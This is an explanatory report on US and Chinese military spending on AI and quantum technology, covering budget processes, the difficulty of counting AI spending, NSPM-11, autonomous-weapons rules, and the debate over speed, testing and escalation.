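# Military Spending on AI and Quantum Technology in the United States and China, and the Risks of Accident and Escalation

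## Military AI, quantum technology and how defence budgets work

The United States and China have the two largest military budgets in the world, and both are spending more on artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum technology. Military AI is machine-learning software used by armed forces. It learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Quantum technology means computers, sensors and communication links that use the behaviour of matter and light at very small scales. Public debate about this spending tends to start from a few very large dollar figures. Understanding them requires some knowledge of what the technologies do and how a government turns a proposal into equipment.

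### What armed forces use AI for

Much military AI is office software. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) offers commercial language models to its whole workforce through a platform called GenAI.mil. An officer might use one to summarise a long regulation or draft a supply request. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026), the public summary of its budget request, sets out plans for the Pentagon to go well beyond this platform and become an "AI-first" organisation.

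Decision support is used closer to combat. The Maven Smart System combines reports and sensor data for commanders and helps their staffs decide how to respond, but people still give the orders. It is part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a wider effort to connect the sensors and headquarters of all the services.

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, a target recognition project that trained software to find and label objects such as vehicles in drone video. Analysts had spent many hours watching the video to do this themselves. Once the software has labelled an object, a person decides whether it matters and whether to attack it.

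Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, a design several decades old, flies to an area, circles until it detects an enemy radar signal, and dives on the source. The original Harpy did this with preset rules and no machine learning, so a weapon can be autonomous without containing AI in the modern sense. Most military AI, in turn, is not built into weapons.

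These uses differ mainly in what happens after a mistake. Someone can correct a bad summary later. If a system mislabels a vehicle, the error does harm only if the person checking the label misses it, but an autonomous weapon acts without a person checking the label first.

### Quantum computing, sensing and communication

Quantum sensing is the closest of the quantum technologies to military use. One kind of sensor uses laser pulses to send a cloud of very cold atoms along two paths at once and then bring the paths back together. Any acceleration shifts the pattern the atoms make when they recombine. The shift grows with the square of the time between pulses, so a longer interval makes the sensor more sensitive but also harder to make small and rugged. A submarine or aircraft with such a sensor could keep track of its position when an enemy jams GPS. The Congressional Research Service's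 *Defense Primer* (2026) on quantum technology reports that the Defense Science Board, a panel of scientific advisers to the Pentagon, judged quantum sensing "poised for mission use". The board expected no benefit from quantum radar, which enthusiasts had hoped would expose stealth aircraft.

A quantum computer uses quantum bits, or qubits. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a qubit can be in a combination of both. A full description of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, but reading out the machine yields only one string of *n* bits, so it does not give 2ⁿ answers at once. A useful algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out and reinforce the right one. Researchers know how to do this only for certain problems, including the mathematics behind much of today's public-key encryption. Qubits are also fragile, and a small vibration or change of temperature can spoil a calculation. In July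 2025 the Pentagon estimated that quantum computers were at least ten years away, though some analysts expect capable machines sooner.

Quantum communication sends quantum states from one place to another. Its best-developed form, quantum key distribution, uses these states to let two parties agree on a secret encryption key. Eavesdropping disturbs the states and can therefore be detected. China completed a network of about 1,250 miles (2,000 km) between Beijing and Shanghai in 2016. Over such distances the link still needs relay stations, where an intruder can intercept the traffic, and the Defense Science Board concluded that the method was neither capable nor secure enough for US military missions. Networks of quantum sensors or computers are at an earlier stage of development.

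### From request to fielding

If the Pentagon wants a new attack drone, the money starts as a line in the budget request, the President's proposal to Congress for a coming fiscal year (FY). The US fiscal year begins on 1 October and is named for the year in which it ends, so FY2027 runs from October 2026 to September 2027. The FY2027 request, which went to Congress in April 2026, includes about $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon, but the request alone does not allow the Pentagon to spend any of it.

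Congress then deals with the drone in two separate laws. The armed services committees write the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy and permits programmes. It does not let the Pentagon commit money, although it has been a fairly reliable guide to what Congress will later fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA. The money comes from an appropriation, which different committees write. Both chambers must pass the same text, and in the Senate it may take 60 of the 100 votes just to end debate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on appropriations. News that lawmakers have "approved" billions for drones can refer to any of these stages. For example, McDaniel (2026) reported in *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars* that the House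 had passed a Pentagon funding bill of more than $1 trillion in July 2026, but passage by one chamber does not provide any money.

After the President signs the appropriation, the White House budget office releases the money in portions, and the Pentagon passes it down to the office that runs the drone programme. When that office signs a contract, it creates an obligation, which makes the government legally liable to pay. The money usually leaves the Treasury later, as the company does the work. The company has to build the drone, and the service has to test it and train people to fly it. Fielding, or deployment, comes last, when operational units receive the drone.

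The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026) traces the FY2026 budget's delayed passage through these stages. The request came out in parts in May and June 2025, although the law sets a February deadline. The House passed its bill in July. The fiscal year then began without an appropriation, and Congress did not enact a stopgap until 42 days later. The stopgap ran out on 30 January 2026. After a second funding gap, of four days, the full-year appropriation became law on 3 February, a third of the way through the fiscal year. It provided $839.2 billion, $8.4 billion more than the Pentagon had requested for the accounts the law covered.

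The Pentagon has operated under a stopgap law, or continuing resolution, in all but 12 of the last 49 fiscal years. FY2027 also began under one, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend. A stopgap generally keeps money flowing at roughly the previous year's rate, but it forbids new programmes and faster production, so the Pentagon can't start a new drone programme or speed up production of a successful drone. The practical effect is less clear. Congress's auditors surveyed 74 weapons and equipment programmes for GAO's *Effects of Continuing Resolutions on Selected Activities and Programs* (2026), and 36 reported delays, for instance in signing contracts or fielding equipment, while 33 reported little or no effect. The auditors did not choose a representative sample, so these results cannot be generalised to the Pentagon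 as a whole.

### Research, procurement and operating money

The Pentagon receives appropriations in different categories and may use each only for its designated purpose. Research money (research, development, test and evaluation) pays to develop and test a drone, for example, and the Pentagon typically has two years to commit it. Procurement money buys the finished drones, and the Pentagon typically has three years to commit it. Operation and maintenance money pays for day-to-day running and repairs and lapses after one year.

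Much of the Pentagon's research money pays for near-term work, while procurement money can buy equipment that arrives years later. In FY2025 the largest share of the main research accounts, $51.8 billion or 37 per cent, went to what the Pentagon calls operational system development, largely upgrades to systems that units already had or that were ready for full production. Basic research, applied research and early technology development together received $18.9 billion, or 13 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on research spending. In procurement, Congress normally provides the whole cost of an item up front, a policy that the Congressional Research Service (2026) calls full funding, so a jump in one year's budget can mean deliveries spread over several later years.

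Software fits these categories badly. A recognition model that engineers retrain every month is in development, in service and under maintenance at the same time. Since its FY2021 budget request, the Pentagon has had a separate research category for software pilot programmes, which it can use to buy, maintain and modernise software. An AI tool in daily use may therefore appear in the budget as research.

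### Reconciliation and classified lines

Congress provides part of the money for AI and drones through another procedure, called reconciliation. It limits Senate debate on a budget bill to 20 hours, so a simple majority can pass the bill without first finding 60 votes to end debate. Both chambers must first adopt a budget resolution that instructs particular committees to write the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) counts 29 reconciliation bills since 1980, of which 24 became law. The Senate's Byrd rule lets any senator object to provisions that have no effect on spending or only an incidental one. A reconciliation bill can therefore provide billions for autonomous weapons, but a senator could challenge a clause telling the Pentagon how to test them.

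The Pentagon calls this money "mandatory", to distinguish it from the "discretionary" money of regular appropriations. Of its FY2027 request, $350 billion was mandatory, including nearly all the money for its largest drone initiative. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said that it wanted the funds for one-time increases and for more freedom over when to commit them. The reconciliation law of July 2025, for example, provided $156.2 billion for defence and allowed more than four years to spend it. The public record for that money is less detailed, however, because the law came without the explanatory documents that normally tie each sum to a budget line, as the Congressional Research Service points out in its review of FY2027 weapons funding. The Pentagon also included $113.3 billion of the 2025 money in its FY2026 request, so adding the 2025 law to that request counts the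 same dollars twice.

The $350 billion had not become law by mid-November 2026. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, reported that the House had adopted a budget resolution with room for only $60 billion for defence and that the Senate had not voted on one before the midterm elections. The Senate Appropriations Committee argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress on drones and munitions depends on steady yearly funding and will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". Its bill would move nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into regular appropriations.

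Some budget lines are secret. Congress sets out the intelligence programmes in a classified annex and includes their amounts in the totals of the public bill. An outsider can therefore know the size of an account but not how much of it pays for secret work, or whether that work involves AI. Adding up the AI programmes that the Pentagon names publicly leaves out any it has not disclosed.

### What counts as AI spending

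Even if every budget line were public, nobody could read off "the AI budget", because there is no clear boundary between AI and other spending. A drone whose autopilot follows fixed rules to hold a course between points on a map does not use machine learning, so a strict count leaves it out. A drone that also has a camera and software trained to recognise tanks does have AI on board, but most of its price still goes on the airframe, motor and warhead. Suppose such a drone costs $50,000, including $5,000 for the recognition software, and the Pentagon buys a thousand. The purchase adds nothing to the AI budget if drones are counted as aircraft, $5 million if only the software counts, and $50 million if the whole drone does.

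The Pentagon's budget headings pose the same problem on a much larger scale. Its FY2027 overview has one heading for AI together with joint command and control, at $58.5 billion, and another for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", at $54.0 billion. Counting both gives a total nearly twice as large as counting only the first. The first heading covers data centres and command networks as well as software, and the second includes drones that a pilot flies by remote control. Both headings also overlap with others in the same document. The $39.2 billion for drones appears under both autonomous systems and the Pentagon's "Drone Dominance" initiative, and the total for air power also includes uncrewed aircraft.

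### China's public budget

China publishes much less detail about its defence budget than the United States does. Each March the government presents a single figure for national defence to the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, as part of the state budget. It publishes no list of programmes, and no committee holds open hearings on drones or software. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party through its Central Military Commission, so it does not have to defend individual purchases before legislators. Secrecy rules cover much of the remaining information. A 2019 defence white paper divided past spending into personnel, training and upkeep, and equipment, but these categories are far too broad to show spending on AI.

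China's official figure probably also leaves out some relevant money. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China draws civilian firms and universities into military development, and a laboratory working on quantum sensors or image recognition may get its funds from a science ministry, a province or a state-owned company. Deciding whether such a grant counts as military spending raises the same classification problem as the drone, but here there is no budget line to examine.

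### Accident, escalation, deterrence and the security dilemma

The main argument for this spending is deterrence, which means persuading an opponent not to attack because the attack would fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains. In the western Pacific, the Pentagon wants a "denial defense" strong enough that China would not expect an attack to succeed. It would run along the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines.

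Such preparations can backfire through what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, a rival cannot be sure that the arms are only for protection, so it arms too, and both may end up less safe. In the 1960s, for example, the Soviet Union began building missile defences around Moscow. The United States worried that its missiles might no longer get through, so it developed missiles that each carried several warheads.

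An accident is unintended harm, whether from a system's failure, misuse in good faith or interaction between systems. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict starts or grows because one side's actions had an effect it did not intend or foresee. It can result from an accident, but also from equipment that works properly. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US warships dropped small signalling charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. The charges worked as designed, but the Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, or that its captain, out of contact with Moscow, might take the explosions for the start of a war.

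## Three views of what the spending means for security

People disagree about whether to welcome the spending. The Pentagon's leaders think the United States has to spend more and move faster to keep China from starting a war. Their critics accept much of the military case but think that testing and law have not kept up with the spending. A few analysts doubt that anyone can judge strength or danger from budget totals.

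### Falling behind is the greater danger

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, are the best-known defenders of higher spending. In testimony on the FY2027 budget, Hegseth described the Pentagon's mission as "Peace Through Strength" and named re-establishing deterrence as one of his priorities. The case that he, Michael and the White House have made in speeches and memoranda has five premises:

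1. Strong enough forces deter a rival from attacking.
2. America's rivals are putting AI and autonomous weapons into their forces and will go on doing so whatever the United States does.
3. Cheap drones in very large numbers make an attack costly, and good software lets the defender find and strike the attacker sooner.
4. The advantage goes to the side that gets new systems to its units first and improves them fastest, so every delay has a price.
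5. Good software also makes fewer mistakes than tired people with poor information, so faster fielding can save lives, including civilian ones.

If all five hold, the United States should spend more and field new systems sooner, and should put up with some accidents to avoid losing its lead.

The argument for cheap drones predates the current administration. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, started the Replicator initiative to field thousands of inexpensive drones within two years and counter China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and troops. A year later Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would delay an invasion for a month while other forces got ready. An invasion fleet has to cross open water in ships that are expensive and slow to replace.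 A defender who relies on a few large bases and warships could lose many of them in the first hours, but an opening strike could not find thousands of drones hidden in trucks and warehouses. The attacker would also use up air-defence missiles on drones that are much cheaper, for example by firing a $300,000 missile at a $3,000 drone.

Hegseth wants to go much further than Replicator. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that he told an Army conference in October that the Pentagon would deal with hundreds of thousands of attack drones this year and millions later. One Army programme is priced at $1 billion for about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. But drones that cheap seldom fly more than a few tens of kilometres, and the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. They could help defend Taiwan's beaches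 if they were already on the island, but stopping ships farther out would take larger, more expensive machines.

The claim that software reduces error addresses the most obvious worry about haste, but the published evidence for it is thin, and some contradicts it. Soldiers misread scenes when they are frightened or exhausted, whereas software does not tire and can compare a camera image with radar data and earlier photographs before it labels a truck as a target. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, cites Bloomberg's 2024 finding that Project Maven software recognised a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good conditions and 30 per cent in snow, while soldiers managed 84 per cent. Image recognition has improved since then, so the comparison may no longer hold, but the Pentagon's leaders have not offered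 a newer one.

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) sent to its commanders in January, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment here means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. An example with invented numbers shows the appeal of this argument. Suppose a war would kill 100,000 people, and fielding a system a year earlier lowers the chance of that war by one in a thousand. Fielding it earlier would then save 100 lives on average, which would justify the haste even if it led to accidents that killed 20. But if haste also added a one in a thousand chance of an accident starting the war, the whole gain would disappear.

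Hegseth has already changed how the Pentagon works to suit this reasoning. He created a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive any requirement not in a statute, and he said that the Pentagon now treats obstacles, including testing and evaluation, as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In October he asked officials to tell him "which rules can be signed away". Michael complains that the Pentagon has used too little AI in the past, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. He told senators in May that his job was to deliver technology "at velocity and scale", according to the Department of War's *War Department's Science Enterprise Maintains Tight Focus on Half Dozen Key Areas*.

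### NSPM-11 as a statement of policy

President Trump made this view official on 5 June 2026, when he signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Its stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", though it does not mention China. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and accused unnamed competitors of deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. He promised that AI would allow precise operations that spare civilians.

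The memorandum has four "pillars". Under "adoption", agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the newest commercial models without delay. "Adaptation" means using commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and building or customising systems where commercial ones are inadequate. "Assurance" covers reliability, testing and control, and requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off or secretly alter a system that troops depend on. "Accountability" prohibits using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for protecting Americans' civil liberties. The memorandum gives less attention to civilians in war zones, offering them only the promise of precision and the general duty to obey applicable law.

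The demand for control over suppliers followed a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude. Anthropic had asked the military to promise not to use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. The Pentagon refused and declared the company a "supply chain risk", as the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) recounts. Under NSPM-11, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

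Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons, and required him to review it every year. Hegseth and the intelligence chiefs had 120 days to speed up purchases of new models and submit standard methods for testing AI. Congress would have to fund a planned test range, since a presidential memorandum cannot. NSPM-11 also cancelled NSM-25, a 2024 memorandum that set out the Biden administration's safeguards for AI in national security.

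Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the result as a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The privacy group EPIC was harsher, accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum still requires testing, and its requirements are more specific than anything in Hegseth's speeches. Whether agencies carry them out will depend on staff and money that the memorandum leaves others to provide.

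### The Chinese case for "intelligentized" warfare

Officers and scholars in the PLA make a similar argument. They describe war as having moved from a mechanized stage, dominated by tanks and ships, to an "informationized" one that depended on sensors and networks. They believe it is now entering an "intelligentized" stage, in which the side with better algorithms understands the battle sooner and acts before its enemy can. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as approaching and warned that the PLA lagged far behind the world's leading militaries and faced a growing "technological generation gap". In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities.

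Elsa Kania, an American researcher, collected many of these writings in *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 study for the Center for a New American Security. She cited Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the science and technology commission under the Central Military Commission, who warned that whoever failed to disrupt would be disrupted. Others expected combat to become too fast for humans to follow, which would force commanders to hand more decisions to machines. PLA writers also saw an opportunity. The United States had invested in aircraft carriers and other large platforms, and a latecomer might be able to threaten them with swarms of cheap drones without building equivalents.

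Both the United States and China thus value large numbers of cheap weapons, see advantages in speed and fear the other's lead. But they want to prevent different attacks. PLA planners worry about an American intervention in what Beijing regards as its own territory. Beijing would see a swarm that kept US carriers away from Taiwan as defensive, while Washington would see it as preparation for an invasion. Paparo's drones could cause similar confusion, with Washington seeing them as defensive and Beijing seeing them as preparation for an intervention.

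Published articles show what the PLA debates, which may differ from what it buys. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that Chinese defence experts in this debate worried about poor data, untrustworthy systems and the danger that AI could make a crisis worse. American officials who describe a rival with no interest in oversight leave these experts out.

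### Spending has outrun testing, law and oversight

The American critics begin with the ways AI goes wrong. Toh and Ayoub make their case at greatest length, and it comes down to four premises:

1. AI systems often fail in conditions that differ from those in which their developers trained them, and no battlefield matches the training data.
2. Asking a person to approve each decision does not reliably catch the mistakes, because people under pressure tend to defer to the machine.
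3. Independent testing and binding rules would catch many faults before anyone gets hurt.
4. The Pentagon is weakening its testing and its rules while it buys more AI and buys it faster.

The Pentagon should therefore field AI no faster than it can test and supervise it. The critics do not want the armed forces to give up AI. Toh and Ayoub accept that it can help to mine data, forecast repairs and organise supplies, and argue that regulation would speed adoption in the long run because soldiers and the public would trust the results.

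They cite a 2021 Air Force test as an example of failure outside training conditions. A target-recognition system detected missile threats correctly only 25 per cent of the time, because the footage came from a different angle from its training images. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, gets worse when commanders have little time and contradictory information. Israel's armed forces say that their analysts check AI-generated targets in Gaza against other sources. But press investigations found that some analysts accepted the software's suggestions with one piece of human intelligence instead of the usual two, and others with none.

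As evidence that testing has declined, Toh and Ayoub cite cuts to the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of 268 weapons systems. Hegseth halved its staff and ended its contractor support. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the office overseeing responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Staff numbers are an indirect measure, since the services run many tests themselves and a small office can do good work. But an office with half its staff and more systems to oversee will probably examine each one less closely.

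The legal part of the argument concerns Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The directive allows exemptions for "urgent military need", which it does not define. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever had to go through the review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that had changed. The wording on tests has also softened. The 2012 version called for tests to "ensure" that a system would minimize failures, while the 2023 version asks only that they "provide sufficient confidence". Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican who chairs a Senate armed services subcommittee, told Michael at a hearing in May that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and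 the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

Secrecy makes all of this hard to check. The Pentagon keeps its inventories of AI systems secret, and companies often keep the workings of their software from the Pentagon. Toh and Ayoub call the result a "triple black box", because an opaque model is part of a classified programme that a private firm runs on its own terms. More of the money goes through "other transactions", contracts exempt from many rules on competition and price disclosure. Spending through these contracts rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In a 2022 review, the Pentagon's innovation unit concluded that the department depended on vendors "to self-monitor" their compliance with its AI principles.

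The critics have allies in Washington. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to write "robust guardrails" into the FY2027 NDAA so that the Pentagon develops AI safely, ethically and legally. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who in June introduced a bill to restrict military AI, warned of "catastrophic consequences that make all of us less safe", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants to keep AI out of nuclear weapons launches altogether. Her office's summary of her bill, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), describes some command decisions as "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide".

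Most governments want international action on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution to hold more talks on them. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China was among 15 that abstained. The United States supported that resolution but opposed the next one, in 2025. More than 120 states have called for a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked governments to conclude by 2026. Many of these states favour a ban on autonomous weapons that nobody can predict or control, and rules for the rest. The United States and Russia oppose a new treaty. China has said it could accept a ban, but it defines the weapons to be banned so narrowly that few would be covered.

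Hegseth's supporters respond that American rules do not bind the PLA, and that a year of extra tests gives China a year to catch up. The critics reply that an unreliable weapon deters nobody. Some of the AI drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine fell short of their advertised range, and Russian jamming defeated their software. An opponent who knew that would have little reason to fear them. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (September 2026) adds that deterrence depends on a human ability "to imagine what comes next", which faster machines do not supply. The critics' argument is strongest for systems that have never faced realistic tests, and weaker where a crude weapon already works and the only question is how many to buy.

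### Budget totals are a poor guide

Hegseth and his critics both tend to assume that more money means more military AI. Some analysts doubt it, for these reasons:

1. Money changes the military balance only once it has become working equipment in trained units.
2. Much of the money in the headlines never gets that far, because Congress does not grant it, the Pentagon does not spend up to a contract's limit, or the product fails.
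3. Budget labels mix AI with other things and miss AI that sits under other headings.
4. Armed forces can absorb only so much in a year, since factories, testers and trained operators take time to build up.

On this view, rising total spending is equally weak evidence of capability and of danger. Better evidence of both is what equipment military units have and whether it works.

The Army's augmented-reality headset is an example of spending that produced little. Microsoft won a contract in 2021 worth up to $22 billion to supply soldiers with headsets that overlay AI-generated information on what they see. By 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and a congressman disclosed that most of the soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. The Army still has no effective prototype and has handed the work to Anduril, a maker of autonomous systems. Counting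 the full $22 billion as military AI spending would have overstated the amount spent by more than $20 billion.

Much of the money in the best-known estimates is the maximum that contracts allow. An Army agreement with the data company Palantir allows up to $10 billion, of which Toh and Ayoub list $71 million as obligated. The agreement was less than a year old at the time, so that share will grow. The same report puts the forecast cost of AI-related programmes at more than $75 billion. Five large items it describes alongside this estimate happen to add up to $75 billion: the headsets, the Palantir agreement, about $9 billion each for cloud computing and autonomous aircraft, and $25 billion for a missile-defence shield. The report describes only the missile-defence money as an appropriation. Yet when the Brennan Center for Justice summarised the research that same month, it said the Pentagon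 had "allocated" at least $75 billion to AI-driven programmes since 2016.

In both the FY2026 and FY2027 budgets, the labels are a poor guide to what the money would buy. Toh and Ayoub note that the $13.4 billion requested for autonomy in FY2026 covers much more than AI but leaves out AI in surveillance, maintenance and office work. Of the $53.6 billion requested for the Drone Dominance initiative in FY2027, only $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed systems. Another $14.4 billion would go to defences against drones and $13.5 billion to "contested logistics", or supplying forces under attack. In October, Hegseth asked for about $50 billion through reconciliation, and Oliverio points out that the budget request does not show whether this is the same money.

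Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, gave the best-known criticism of alarm over military AI budgets in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars usually reserve the term "arms race" for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because each is reacting to the other. Scharre argued that military AI did not fit, since by the estimate he used it took less than one per cent of the US defence budget. He added that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, so nobody can count it the way they count warheads. He still thought that, even without large budgets, competition could push armed forces to cut corners on safety and could speed up combat until people lost control of it.

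The budget share in Scharre's argument is out of date. Autonomous and remotely operated systems alone make up nearly 4 per cent of the Pentagon's FY2027 request, although that figure includes the full cost of drones and Congress has not approved all of the money. His worry about haste has, if anything, become more relevant since Hegseth told commanders that military AI would be a race.

Few people today defend the whole sceptical case, but several defend parts of it. Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* described AI contracts in October 2025 as a "sliver" of military spending, though a fast-growing one. Vagle's *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (2026) argues that people who expect China to "win the AI race" if America slows down misjudge what China can do. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a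 large Soviet lead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful.

There are two objections to this scepticism. First, a budget announcement can affect a rival even if the money never arrives, because Chinese planners have to decide how to respond before they know what Congress will do. Second, some of the most worrying changes cost very little. An update that lets an existing drone choose its own targets might hardly show up in a budget, so a small or disappointing total is not reassuring. Scharre's own argument supports this second objection.

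### What the three views have in common

No one in this debate thinks AI is useless in war, and no side openly wants machines to decide on their own whom to kill. Vice President JD Vance has said that humans must make decisions over life and death. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cited his remark to support its call for stricter rules. Representative Don Beyer, who is sponsoring a bipartisan bill on human oversight, said nearly the same thing as Vance, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

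Both sides agree on human control, but the term is broad enough to cover different positions. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might meet that standard by deciding where and when to release a drone that then picks its own targets. Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon to specify how much human oversight there must be between identifying a target and firing at it.

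Agreement on testing is similarly loose. NSPM-11 requires it and the critics want more of it, but the disagreement is over who should do it and whether a weapon should wait for the results. The NDAA that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June includes both positions. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the bill stresses human judgment and responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

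Hegseth and the budget sceptics agree that the Pentagon is bad at turning money into equipment. He concludes that it needs fewer rules and more money, while the sceptics see the amount spent as a poor measure of anything. The critics share the sceptics' complaint about the public record, because nobody can supervise a programme without knowing what it is.

### Where they part

Most of the disagreement is about facts, but some is about values, such as how many accidents a country should accept to lower the risk of war.

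All three views depend on the size of the build-up. The case for moving quickly is stronger if China is spending as much as American officials fear. If the American totals consist largely of requests and contract limits rather than money spent, there is less reason either to expect deterrence or to fear recklessness.

Even a large sum might not get weapons to units any sooner. Hegseth's plan is based on the assumption that it will once the rules are removed, and critics who warn that spending has grown faster than oversight also assume that it will. Evidence that the money goes unspent or is spent on failed products would weaken both positions.

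Hegseth and the Brennan Center disagree most sharply about whether faster deployment causes more accidents. Hegseth's position depends on better software reducing errors faster than haste adds new ones, or at least on the extra accidents staying small. The critics are right if rushed systems fail more often than tested ones and the people supervising them miss the failures.

Even if accidents are rare, the Pentagon's argument could prove wrong because of escalation. Deterrence works if China sees American drones as a reason not to attack. But the same drones could make war more likely if they create a security dilemma, or if machines act before leaders can talk. The sceptics also question whether the spending is large enough, or whether the two countries react to each other closely enough, to count as an arms race.

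Misjudging how soon quantum technology will mature could endanger a country's security. If a country fell years behind, a rival could read its encrypted messages with a quantum computer or find its nuclear-armed submarines more easily with quantum sensors. These risks would support the fear of losing a lead. But if quantum computers that can break encryption are still far off, and new encryption can be in place before they arrive, the United States could protect its secrets without being the first to build one.

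## How much the United States spends on military AI

The US government publishes no total for its spending on military AI. The Pentagon requested $0.9 billion under the heading of AI for FY2020. For FY2027 it requested more than $100 billion for AI, drones and related equipment. Part of the increase is because the two requests cover different things, and most of the rest is money that Congress has not provided. The regular spending bills before Congress in November 2026 probably include between $24 billion and $30 billion for AI and autonomous systems. That range is an estimate because the bills don't list AI separately.

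### Requests and grants since FY2020

Until FY2025, the Pentagon's budget announcements usually gave one small figure for AI. It covered projects such as Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, an office created in 2018 to spread AI through the services. Drones had a separate figure. For FY2026 the Pentagon highlighted a category for autonomous systems, which includes whole drones, and for FY2027 it grouped AI with command networks.

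| Budget | Requested | Provided by Congress | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2020 | $0.9 billion | No matching total | AI and machine learning; uncrewed and autonomous systems had a separate $3.7 billion |
| FY2021 | $0.8 billion | No matching total | AI; autonomy had a separate $1.7 billion |
| FY2022 | $0.9 billion | No matching total | AI |
| FY2023 | $1.1 billion | No matching total | Unclassified AI |
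| FY2024 | $1.8 billion | No matching total | AI, including computing platforms and staff training |
| FY2025 | $1.8 billion | No matching total; stopgap funding all year | AI |
| July 2025 reconciliation law | Not applicable | At least $1.4 billion | Clauses that name AI, available over several years |
| FY2026 | $13.4 billion | No matching total | Autonomous systems; counter-drone defence had a separate $3.1 billion |
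| FY2027 | $58.5 billion | Nothing final by late November 2026 | AI and joint command networks; autonomous systems had a separate $54.0 billion |

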